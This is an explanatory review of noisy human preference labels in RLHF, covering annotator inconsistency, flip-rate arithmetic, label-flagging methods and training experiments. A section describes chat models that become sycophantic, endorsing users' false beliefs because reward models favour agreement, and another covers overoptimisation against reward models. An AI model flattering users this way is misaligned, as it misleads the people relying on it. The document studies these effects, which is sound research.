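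Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 papers, out of more than 80,000 in computational linguistics, that report how consistently annotators label the same item when they see it again. Most of these studies repeated items within a single session, when annotators may still have remembered their first answers.

For their own experiment, Abercrombie and colleagues chose 50 items with high disagreement among the original annotators from each of four existing datasets. Sixteen crowd workers labelled them all twice, two weeks apart. In the two social tasks, they judged whether a text was offensive and whether its sentiment was positive, negative or neither. The two linguistic tasks were textual entailment (whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither) and anaphora (whether an expression refers to anything).

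| | Agreement with others | Agreement with oneself | Share of disagreement that inconsistency could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | 68.3% | 74.4% | 81% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 85% |
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% | 66% |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% | 82% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% | 77% |

The last column divides how often annotators disagreed with themselves by how often they disagreed with others, as a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement inconsistency could explain. Overall, these rates were 25.8% and 33.3%, which gives about three quarters. If some annotators remembered their earlier answers, the true share is higher.

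This inconsistency was common to all the workers, who individually matched their own earlier answers between 67.5% and 81.5% of the time. Abercrombie and colleagues found almost the same average, 74.5%, in an earlier study of hate speech with a similar delay.

The gap between annotators' agreement with themselves and their agreement with others was widest on entailment, a task that has little to do with values. Perhaps some annotators accept a conclusion that is merely likely, while others require it to be certain. The researchers had expected annotators to be more consistent on the social tasks, where people are supposed to hold firm views of their own, but the results did not support this. With 50 items per task, the differences between tasks are only rough estimates, and all the figures would probably be higher for items that people find easier.

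Abercrombie and colleagues also tried to validate their matrix, without success. Two researchers labelled each item subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and these labels had no significant relationship with either kind of agreement. But the two researchers agreed poorly on the labels, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task, so the test was unlikely to confirm the matrix even if it is sound.

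### Ten people, three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small repeat test that, unlike those tasks, asked people which of two AI responses they prefer. Participants compared two responses to a question from their own ChatGPT history, and one of the responses drew on personal information about them. The instructions asked which answer they would prefer to receive, so the standard to apply was clearly their own.

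Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First answer | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

We might expect people who know exactly whose taste they are reporting to be more consistent than this, especially after only three days. The researchers had also selected pairs that differed substantially, which should have made the choice easier. But participants could answer "about the same", and switching to that answer presumably counted as a mismatch, so some of the 24 mismatches may have been mild changes of mind rather than reversals.

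The sample is too small for firm conclusions. If the 75 comparisons were independent, the 68.0% would have a margin of error of about 11 points. The real margin is probably wider because only ten people made the comparisons, and one or two inconsistent participants could have moved the result noticeably. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences has a margin of about 22 points, so it could be due to chance. People may well be less consistent about slight preferences, but this test doesn't establish that. The researchers nevertheless relied on this difference when they built and tested their reward model on strong preferences alone.

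### Are the answers preferences at all?

Ghafouri and colleagues base a general criticism of RLHF on this kind of inconsistency. They argue that before developers decide how to combine people's preferences, they should check whether the labels record preferences at all. They propose testing whether an annotator gives the same answer at a later time, under a different wording, with the options in a different order, and on other items that involve the same value. They accept that none of these tests would identify people who understand "helpful" differently but each apply their own meaning consistently.

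PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot responses, includes pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person. Among 683 such pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases. In 44 of these cases the exchanges were identical, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. One annotator rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

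Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 inconsistent cases as empty answers, meaning answers with no preference behind them, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. Because all 44 cases were already known to be inconsistent, these proportions don't show how common empty answers are in PRISM as a whole. The classification is also partly circular, because the researchers call an answer empty when the content gives no plausible basis for a preference, and then report that all the inconsistencies on generic content, such as greetings, were empty answers.

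The wording test used data from PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful various prompts were. The researchers found three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent in meaning. An annotator's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons, and by 16 to 30 points in another 12.5%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and ignore its alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron and suppressing automatic shutdown. A hurried reader could mistake the second request for an engineering question, so the difference may be a lapse rather than a sign of an unstable view.

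Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency persists even among annotators who pass attention checks. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of it, so a developer couldn't easily use those traits to screen out inconsistent annotators in advance.

The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Researchers who filtered out highly inconsistent annotators found that the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency biases the verdict towards leniency, rather than adding random noise that cancels out.

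Filtering flips some majority verdicts, but that doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. Someone who rates every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a filter based on the size of the gaps may keep strict annotators only because they are strict. Removing any group of annotators will also flip some close majorities, so the 18.6% would be more informative if compared with the figure for removing the same number at random. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

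### More than one acceptable answer

Other researchers worry about the opposite mistake, discarding real views as noise. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. A reward model trained on the more popular answer would learn to score the other lower. The question is descriptive but contains an ambiguous term, so annotators can give different answers without having different values.

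Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge responses to 107 prompts, many of them about cultural or religious matters. For each prompt, three participants marked each of three responses as acceptable or not. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority of the judges. The researchers take this as evidence that several valid perspectives coexist and that choosing a single best response hides them.

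Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, two or more responses would have won a majority on about 80% of the prompts, close to the observed 79%. High acceptance alone could therefore explain the 79%, so the figure isn't evidence that cultural perspectives guided their choices. The reasons participants wrote for each judgement are better evidence of this, since some describe coherent local or practical considerations.

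The figure shows that choosing a single winner discards many responses that most judges found acceptable. However, participants never said which response they preferred, and someone who accepts two answers may still like one much more.

Munir and colleagues argue more broadly that disagreement carries information about the people who disagree, and that majority votes erase minority views. The studies of hate speech and street safety support this for some subjects. But their review is a thematic reading of the literature, so it can't establish how much disagreement reflects who the annotators are. Its search terms also included "perspectivis*" and "epistemic justice", which would tend to bring in papers sympathetic to the argument.

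Having people label the same items again could test the two views against each other. If Chua and colleagues' participants were judging from settled cultural standpoints, they should accept much the same responses a month later. If they were improvising, many of their answers should change. But the study recorded each judgement only once. The memory study repeated its questions, but every participant judged different pairs, so its 68.0% can't be compared with agreement between people. Abercrombie and colleagues measured both agreement between people and people's agreement with themselves, though not for preferences. On 14.5% of their heavily disputed items, people were consistent with themselves but disagreed with one another. On 36.5%, they agreed poorly both with others and with themselves.

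## What an agreement rate says about the noise in preference labels

Few projects ask an annotator the same question twice, so a developer who wants to know how noisy its preference labels are usually has only the agreement rate, which is the share of pairs on which two people chose the same response. In the Reddit summary project, this rate was 73%. The other 27% can't be taken as the share of bad labels, because at most one of two people who disagree can have recorded the wrong choice, while two people who agree may both have done so. Estimating noise from the agreement rate requires an assumption about why people disagree, and several very different assumptions fit the same 73%.

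### Disagreement on close pairs

Most reward models turn scores into choices with the *Bradley–Terry model*, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, give the version that developers use for language models. Each response has a reward $r$, a number for how good it is, and the chance that an annotator prefers response A to response B is a logistic function of the difference:

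$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

If $p$ is this chance, two annotators who choose independently will agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$.

| Difference in reward | Chance of preferring the better response | Chance that two annotators agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

The model therefore predicts some disagreement on close pairs. If every pair in a dataset differed by about 1.65, two annotators would agree 73% of the time without either making a mistake. The disagreement is useful because developers estimate how much better A is from the share of people who prefer it. If annotators were unanimous on every pair, the formula would fit best with infinitely large differences.

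This makes it easy to count the same disagreement twice. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) describes a test in which researchers flipped labels at rates that depended on the pair, reasoning that annotators are more likely to mislabel pairs with similar reward scores. That may be true, but under Bradley–Terry people would split on those pairs even without mislabelling, so a split is not evidence of it.

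### From agreement to a flip rate

The usual conversion ignores how close the pairs are. It assumes that every pair has a right answer and that each annotator independently records the wrong one with the same probability $e$, the *flip rate*. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate $a$ is

$$a = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

Multiplying out and rearranging gives $(1-2e)^2 = 2a - 1$, and therefore

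$$e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

An agreement rate of 77% implies a flip rate of about 13%, and 73% implies about 16%. At 63% agreement, the flip rate would be about 24.5%.

Annotators who were wrong 84% of the time would also agree on 73% of pairs, so the equation has a second solution. The conversion assumes that people are right more often than not, which an agreement rate can't confirm.

Ties cause a more practical problem, because the agreement rate depends on how they are counted. In a check for *RRHF* (2023), crowd workers compared 30 pairs of chatbot responses. Two workers gave the same answer 57.7% of the time but did not contradict each other 84.4% of the time, presumably because one often called a tie where the other picked a winner. The first figure converts to a flip rate of 30% and the second to 8.5%. Neither figure is precise with so few pairs, but the choice between them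 matters far more than the difference between 73% and 77%.

### Two other ways to reach 73%

Now suppose annotators never make mistakes on clear pairs but choose at random when two responses are about equally good. If 46% of pairs are clear and 54% are about equally good, two annotators will agree on all of the clear pairs and half of the others, for a total of 46% + 27% = 73%.

Suppose instead that nobody chooses at random, and that about 84% of people always prefer the shorter response while 16% always prefer the longer one. Two people drawn from this population will agree 0.84² + 0.16² of the time, which is again 73%. These labels contain no noise, but the arithmetic is the same as for random errors, with the smaller group's share in place of the flip rate.

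The Bradley–Terry model can represent both the random errors and the coin tosses. If the two responses in every pair differ in score by 1.65, the model produces the same labels as a flip rate of 16%. If the scores are equal in some pairs and very far apart in the rest, it produces coin tosses on the equal pairs and almost complete agreement on the others. Real pairs are probably somewhere between these two cases. In the Reddit project, agreement depended heavily on which summaries people were comparing, so a single flip rate for every pair can't be right.

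In any such mixture with 73% agreement, between 16% and 27% of labels go against the more popular choice, counting half the labels on an evenly divided pair. The formula's 16% is therefore a minimum, reached only if every pair is equally hard.

Researchers could better separate the explanations by also measuring how often a person repeats their own choice and how often two separate three-person panels reach the same majority choice.

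| | Random errors | Clear pairs and coin tosses | Two opposed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people agree | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| One person repeats her choice | 73% | 73% | 100% |
| Two majorities of three agree | 87% | 73% | 87% |

The repeat tests described earlier used other items, some of them chosen because they were contentious. Even so, their overall rates of 68% to 75% are far enough below 100% that opposed groups are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

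### What a majority of three annotators changes

Under random errors, a majority of three is wrong if exactly two annotators are wrong or all three are:

$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3$$

With a flip rate of 16%, the majority of three labels is wrong about 7% of the time, so majority voting removes more than half of the errors. It doesn't help on coin-toss pairs, because the majority of three random choices is as random as a single choice. That majority may still mislead the developer by looking more considered than one label.

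When labelers fall into two groups with opposed preferences, majority voting makes the labels more uniform but not more accurate. The smaller group's preference determines 16% of single labels but only 7% of majority labels, and this share falls further with larger panels. Someone looking only at the labels would see the same improvement if the errors were random.

The Reddit project offers a rough test. Taking the majority of three labelers raised the match with the researchers' choices from 72% to 77%. If a single researcher made each of those choices, the match should have risen to about 78% if disagreements came from random errors or opposed groups, and not at all if they came from coin tosses. The observed 77% suggests that many disagreements were on pairs where most people would lean the same way. This evidence is weak because the pairs that enough labelers had judged may have been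 easier.

Methods more elaborate than voting face the same difficulty. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues rightly object that standard training treats pairs that divided the annotators the same as pairs on which they were unanimous. They instead estimate how reliable each annotator is and infer a hidden true label for each pair. This should work well if disagreement comes from carelessness. But if a stable 16% of people like long answers, a method that infers one true label could easily misclassify them as unreliable annotators.

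### How many more labels noise requires

Random errors also have a price in data. Score a label as +1 if it records the right answer and −1 if it records the wrong one. Without errors, the average score is 1. With a flip rate of $e$, it is $(1-e) - e$, or $1 - 2e$, so a flip rate of 16% reduces the signal to 0.68 of its full strength. Collecting more labels compensates, but slowly, because the random error in an average falls only with the square root of the number of labels. The number of labels therefore has to grow by a factor of roughly

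$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2} = \frac{1}{2a-1}$$

If $a$ is the agreement rate, $1/(2a - 1)$ is about 1.9 at 77% agreement, 2.2 at 73% and 3.8 at 63%. For balanced preference labels, $2a - 1$ equals kappa, so the developer can divide 1 by kappa to get the same result.

Chowdhury and colleagues derive the same factor for a version of direct preference optimisation that corrects for flips. For each label, their method subtracts a fraction of the penalty that the opposite label would have produced, so the effects of the flips cancel on average. They prove that training with this correction needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels as ordinary training on clean data to guarantee the same quality.

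Their proof assumes that clean preferences follow Bradley–Terry, that every label is equally likely to be flipped, and that the developer knows this probability. In practice, the researchers choose it by testing several values. The simple factor also applies to a simplified language model, whose choices depend on a weighted sum of fixed features, and requires the training responses to vary in all of those features. The factor is a ratio of two upper limits on the data needed, so the actual ratio could be different.

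In their analysis, the flips come on top of the ordinary Bradley–Terry disagreement, whereas the figure of 2.2 comes from counting all disagreement as flips, so it probably overstates how many extra labels the developer needs. For example, if every pair differed in reward by 2, annotators would agree 79% of the time without any flips, and a flip rate of only 5.5% would bring agreement down to 73%. The developer would then need about 1.3 times as many labels as if the labels on those pairs had no flips.

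If the disagreement comes from coin tosses, the factor is again 2.2, because only 46% of the labels fall on clear pairs. The developer should spend the extra money on new pairs, since more labels on a coin-toss pair would only confirm that it is a coin toss. If the disagreement comes from two opposed groups, extra labels measure the 84-to-16 split more precisely but don't bring the groups closer to agreement.

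When errors are random, labeling new pairs is also better than adding labels to existing ones. Collecting three labels per pair reduces the flip rate to 7%, which cuts the factor from 2.2 to about 1.35. But because each pair uses three labels, the total is about 4 labels for every clean one, compared with 2.2 for single labels on more pairs. This supports the Reddit project's decision to collect one label for most pairs, as long as new pairs are cheap to generate.

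### Flagged labels in five datasets

Some recent estimates of noise don't use agreement between people. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a program called Cleanlab to flag suspicious labels in five datasets and reported the flagged share as the estimated noise.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
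| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's early data on helpful and harmless responses. If 38.97% of its labels were random flips, two annotators would agree on only 52% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Even a perfect reward model would match only 61% of held-out labels, which is hard to reconcile with HelpSteer2's report that reward models trained on the helpfulness data reach a maximum of about 70%. People who compare responses to these prompts also seem to agree much more often than 52% of the time. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that two of its authors independently judged 200 comparisons and agreed on 78%, which corresponds to a flip rate of about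 13%. The comparison is loose because they judged newer responses and were not crowd workers, but the gap between 13% and 39% is very large.

HelpSteer's 3.58% looks too low because, as a flip rate, it would mean 93% agreement between annotators. Nobody can check that agreement directly, since HelpSteer had only one annotator per response. But when several annotators first rated helpfulness for its successor, HelpSteer2, their weighted kappa was 0.465.

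Cleanlab's method, described in *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019), explains much of the difference. It predicts each item's label using a model trained on other items. For each label, it then averages the probability that the model assigns to that label on items that carry it, and uses this average as a threshold. If responses labelled "good" receive an average probability of 0.7 of being good, the method flags a response labelled "bad" when the model gives it a probability of at least 0.7 of being good.

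A flag therefore means the label conflicts with the model's prediction. Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds exactly the wrong labels under certain conditions, chiefly that the model's errors are never large enough to push a prediction across the threshold. They acknowledge that without such a condition, nobody can separate label noise from model error. They also assume that every item has one true label, and that the chance of a mistake depends only on that label, not the item. Pan and colleagues themselves argue that this last assumption fails for preference data, because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement.

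If a model can't predict the labels at all, its predictions all stay close to one value. The threshold is the average of these predictions, so about half of the responses fall on the wrong side of it by chance, and the method would flag about half of the dataset. It flagged 47.77% of SHP, which may show only that the model could hardly predict SHP's labels.

HH-RLHF's labels would be hard to predict in this study even if no annotator had made a mistake. The dataset contains about 169,000 pairs, according to *TPMM-DPO* (2026), so the 321,600 samples must be single responses, presumably with "chosen" counted as good and "rejected" as bad. But an excellent response may have been rejected for a slightly better one, and a poor response may have been chosen over a worse one. A model given one response at a time will often contradict such labels and be right about the response. For HelpSteer, the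 researchers converted each response's own helpfulness rating to a yes-or-no label. Comparing the two percentages therefore means comparing two kinds of label as much as how carefully the annotators worked.

A low percentage doesn't guarantee quality either. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4. If GPT-4 consistently overrates long answers, the model will learn to do the same, and the method will flag the few labels that favor shorter answers. Pan and colleagues nevertheless cite the low percentages for HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF to justify treating those labels as ground truth in their experiments.

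Other ways of flagging unreliable labels give different results. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, 2024) reports that over 25% of Anthropic's dataset had little or no agreement with a committee of reward models. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) used GPT-4 to relabel the same data four times and find ambiguous pairs, so its results partly measure how consistent GPT-4 is.

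Labels that conflict with a known reward can be just as hard to interpret. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that in two tasks with a simulated robot hand, 60% and 55% of human choices contradicted the reward programmed into the simulator, and describes this as exceptionally noisy labelling. Random choices would contradict the reward only half the time. Unless the higher rates are due to chance in a small sample, the people were probably judging something that the programmed reward left out.

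In a later paper, *CleanRM*, an overlapping team (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) says that noise rates that vary from item to item generally can't be worked out from noisy labels alone, so their method also requires a small set of clean labels, from an expert audit or repeated annotation. They illustrate the variation with two pairs of responses. In the first, the user asks to move an appointment to 10 AM and one response moves it to 2 PM. In the second, one response offers practical help and the other offers sympathy. The researchers describe both responses in the second pair as reasonable, but still suppose that the true preference is for practical help and that annotators who choose sympathy may be adding noise. An expert can confirm that 2 PM is wrong, but the expert's "clean" label for the second pair would be one more person's preference.

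## How noisy preference labels affect training

Training gives a mistaken label the same weight as a correct one. The effect of the mistakes on the finished system depends mostly on whether they are random or biased in one direction.

Suppose an accurate answer deserves a score 1 point higher than a flattering one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, unbiased annotators would pick the accurate answer 73% of the time. If 16% of the labels then flip at random, that share falls to 66%, and the reward model still scores the accurate answer higher, but by 0.65 points instead of 1.

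Now suppose that no labels flip, but annotators enjoy flattery and give the flattering answer 1.5 extra points. They pick the accurate answer only 38% of the time, so the reward model learns a difference of −0.5 and ranks the two answers in the wrong order. Collecting more labels only makes the estimate of that wrong difference more precise.

### Random flips flatten the rewards

If a share $p$ of annotators truly prefers the better response and labels flip with probability $\eta$, the share recorded in its favour is

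$$(1-\eta)\,p + \eta\,(1-p)$$

The reward model learns the score difference that would produce this recorded share. The results for a flip rate of 16% are as follows.

| True difference | Share preferring the better response | Recorded share | Learned difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 66% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 88% | 76% | 1.15 |
| 5 | 99% | 84% | 1.62 |

The learned rewards keep responses in the same order, but large differences between them shrink more than small ones. The learned difference can't exceed 1.66, however bad the worse response is, because 16% of the labels will still favour it. A dangerous answer is therefore penalised only a little more than a dull one. A developer can compensate for smaller rewards by training harder, but that doesn't restore the relative size of the penalties for serious and minor faults.

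In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested this on Anthropic's early preference data by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of pairs. The average score difference between chosen and rejected responses halved when about 16% of pairs were swapped for an 86-million-parameter reward model, and about 33% for a 2-billion-parameter one. According to the formula, a fully trained model's average difference should halve by 25% at the latest, so the second figure is higher than expected. Both models made only one pass through the data, which may explain the discrepancy.

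Accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checks only accuracy could easily miss the damage. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and even with 30% swapped, the model ranked more than 61% of held-out pairs correctly.

Wu also had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt. With half the labels swapped, the model's picks were no better than random, as expected, because such labels contain no information. The scores it gave its picks still rose with the number of candidates, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of two. A developer watching those scores would think that selection was working.

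### Early experiments with known noise

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) measures how errors in preference labels affect the trained model. The researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. A much larger reward model supplied the "true" preferences, so the researchers could control the amount of noise exactly. They used the same reward model to measure the *win rate*, which is how often the trained model's responses beat those of the model it started from.

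Adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when noise was above 40%. Training still helped slightly at 45% noise but made the model worse at 50%.

The need for more labels as noise increases helps explain this pattern. By the earlier formula, a developer needs about 1.6 times as many labels at 10% noise than with noiseless labels, 6 times as many at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. A dataset of fixed size can still be large enough at moderate noise, but it quickly becomes too small as the flip rate approaches 50%.

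Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of label noise: random flips, errors that were more likely when the two responses were close in quality, and errors from an imprecise reward model. At the same noise rate, all three did about the same harm. None of them consistently favoured one kind of response, so the result doesn't extend to systematic error. Dropping close pairs helped against the last two kinds of noise, even when it removed more than half the data, but did nothing against random flips. However, the researchers found the close pairs by using the reward model that defined the true preferences, and a real developer has no such model.

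In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) studied label noise together with *overoptimisation*, which happens when a developer optimises so hard against a reward model that its scores keep rising while the true quality of the responses starts to fall. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model from the open Pythia family to follow instructions, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels.

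The test flipped 25% of the labels because annotators disagree about that often. But two annotators who each independently flip about 15% of labels would disagree 25% of the time. If each flipped 25%, they would agree only 62.5% of the time, so the test was harsher than intended.

As a remedy, they trained five reward models on the same labels, each from a different random starting point, and then either used the lowest of the five scores or subtracted a penalty when the five disagreed. When used to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses, these ensembles improved final quality over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Averaging the five scores also helped, but it didn't prevent overoptimisation with noisy labels. Because all five models learned from the same labels, they would share any systematic error in them, and checking for disagreement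 between the models would not detect it.

### Tests on newer models

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* repeats this kind of test on two newer open models, with GPT-5 as the judge. The reward model rows use a reward model to pick the best of 20 responses, while the DPO rows use a chat model trained directly on the pairs. The figures are win rates against the model before preference training.

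| Method | Model | Task | No added flips | 20% added | 40% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Llama-3.2-3B | Dialogue | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Reward model | Llama-3.2-3B | Summaries | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Reward model | Qwen-3-1.7B | Dialogue | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Reward model | Qwen-3-1.7B | Summaries | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |
| DPO | Llama-3.2-3B | Dialogue | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
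| DPO | Llama-3.2-3B | Summaries | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| DPO | Qwen-3-1.7B | Dialogue | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| DPO | Qwen-3-1.7B | Summaries | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |

On average, the first 20 percentage points of added label flips lowered the win rate by about 4 points with reward models and 7 with DPO. The next 20 lowered it by about 10 points with either method. As in 2024, noise does more damage as it approaches 50%.

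The original labels were already noisy, so the columns understate the total noise. If 16% of the original labels were wrong, the three columns would correspond to total error rates of about 16%, 30% and 43%. The original error rate may be higher for the dialogue data. When Wu asked 50 people to judge pairs from Anthropic's data, their judgments matched the recorded labels only 56.1% of the time.

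The newer models may tolerate noise somewhat better than T5-Large, since their win rates fell less steeply at high noise. But this comparison is weak because the judges, models and starting labels all differ. Both models are also small by current standards.

Other recent tests had similar results. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained without added noise scored 0.843 on RewardBench, a set of test pairs with known preferred answers, and those trained with 25% random labels scored 0.804. This test was mild because a random label is right about half the time, so only about 12.5% of the labels were flipped. Consistent shifts in how annotators used the rating scale had almost no effect, so a systematic error seems to do little harm if it doesn't change which response is rated higher. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that DPO's performance fell rapidly when flips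 depended on the pair.

### Learning to agree with the user

The best-studied systematic error in preference data is annotators' tendency to favor responses that agree with the user. *Sycophancy* is when a chat model endorses a user's false belief to please them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examines the helpfulness part of Anthropic's preference data as a possible source of this behavior. The researchers described each pair of responses by 23 features and estimated how well each feature predicted the annotator's choice when the others were held equal. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors, though annotators also favored truthful responses.

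Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training can turn a small taste into a large change in behaviour. In the standard mathematical description, training multiplies the original probability of each response by

$$e^{\beta r}$$

and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here $r$ is the learned reward and $\beta$ measures how hard the developer optimises. Suppose a model originally agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and the reward model gives every agreeing response 0.5 points more than every correction. Agreement then rises to 41% at $\beta = 1$, 76% at $\beta = 4$ and 98% at $\beta = 10$.

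Random flips would reduce the 0.5 but not reverse it. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that sycophancy rises when agreeing responses are overrepresented among those with high rewards. The effect nearly disappears when the original model almost never agrees with the false claim, because training has little agreement to amplify.

They also derive a penalty on agreement just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. The penalty should apply only when the user is wrong, which requires a way to detect the user's errors.

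The latest evidence suggests people's preference for agreement is weaker and less uniform than earlier work implied. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how strongly responses in three preference datasets validated the user, and also recorded whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which people preferred the more validating response minus the share in which they preferred the less validating one.

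| Gap | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Some of the preference for agreement is therefore a preference for correct answers. But when the moral or interpersonal claim was invalid, users of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on responses, still strongly favoured responses that validated it. Annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset designed to record diverse values across five countries, slightly favoured responses that resisted it. The researchers suggest that the instructions and the choice of annotators partly explain the difference.

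Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple claim that annotators generally prefer flattery. But their figures don't control for length, accuracy and other features, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2023 figures.

A weak preference can also matter. Excluding ties, people in Anthropic's data preferred the more validating response 59% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.35. If a reward model learned that difference for all agreement, including agreement with false claims, the 30% in the example would rise to 64% at $\beta = 4$. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge the similar risk that a dataset full of valid claims could reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a general link between agreement and reward.

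Quality control based on agreement between annotators can miss biases that the annotators share, such as a preference for responses that agree with their own views. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about shared working conditions.

### Mistaken beliefs about the system in training

Annotators can also misjudge what the trained system will be able to do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car with two possible routes, a short one along a cliff and a long one well away from it. An annotator who thinks the trained car will drive perfectly prefers the short route. If its driving turns out to be mediocre, training on her preference may lead the car to take that route and go off the cliff.

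The researchers prove a limit on the resulting loss. Let $\delta$ be the error in the annotator's estimate of how well things will go after one particular action in one situation. The trained system's expected total reward then falls short of the best achievable by at most

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the limit is 10 times $\delta$, and at 0.99 it is 100 times, so the guarantee can be very loose. The proof assumes noiseless preferences between single actions and a system that stores a separate choice for every situation and obeys every preference. Chat models don't work this way.

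The extension of the result to several mistaken beliefs uses only the largest $\delta$, which looks too optimistic. If an annotator overrates one action by $\delta$ and underrates another by $\delta$, she can prefer the first even when it is almost $2\delta$ worse.

In a simulated grid with cliffs, accurate beliefs produced the best results at three of four levels of system clumsiness. A test with people supports the premise that such beliefs affect preferences. Participants who had seen a video of a car crashing later chose cautious driving more often than those who had seen it drive well. The effect was small, with 46 people per group, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. Still, it shows how one introductory video could push all of a project's annotators in the same direction.

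### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

During training, a formula called the *loss* measures how badly the model fits each label, and training reduces it. If a developer knows the flip rate $\epsilon$, she can correct this loss with the method of Chowdhury and colleagues described earlier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for DPO:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,L(y_w, y_l) - \epsilon\,L(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

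$L(y_w, y_l)$ is the ordinary loss with the recorded label taken as correct, and $L(y_l, y_w)$ is the same loss with the winner and loser swapped. At a flip rate of 16%, the method multiplies the first loss by 1.24 and subtracts 0.24 times the second.

*Unbiased Alignment* starts from the recorded share instead. If $\Delta$ is the model's score for the recorded winner minus its score for the loser, and $a = \eta/(1-\eta)$, the corrected loss is

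$$L = -\log\frac{e^{\Delta} + a}{e^{\Delta} + 1}$$

With $a = 0$, this is the ordinary loss, under which labels that strongly contradict the model's predictions affect training the most. With a positive $a$, those labels have almost no effect, because the formula treats them as probably flipped.

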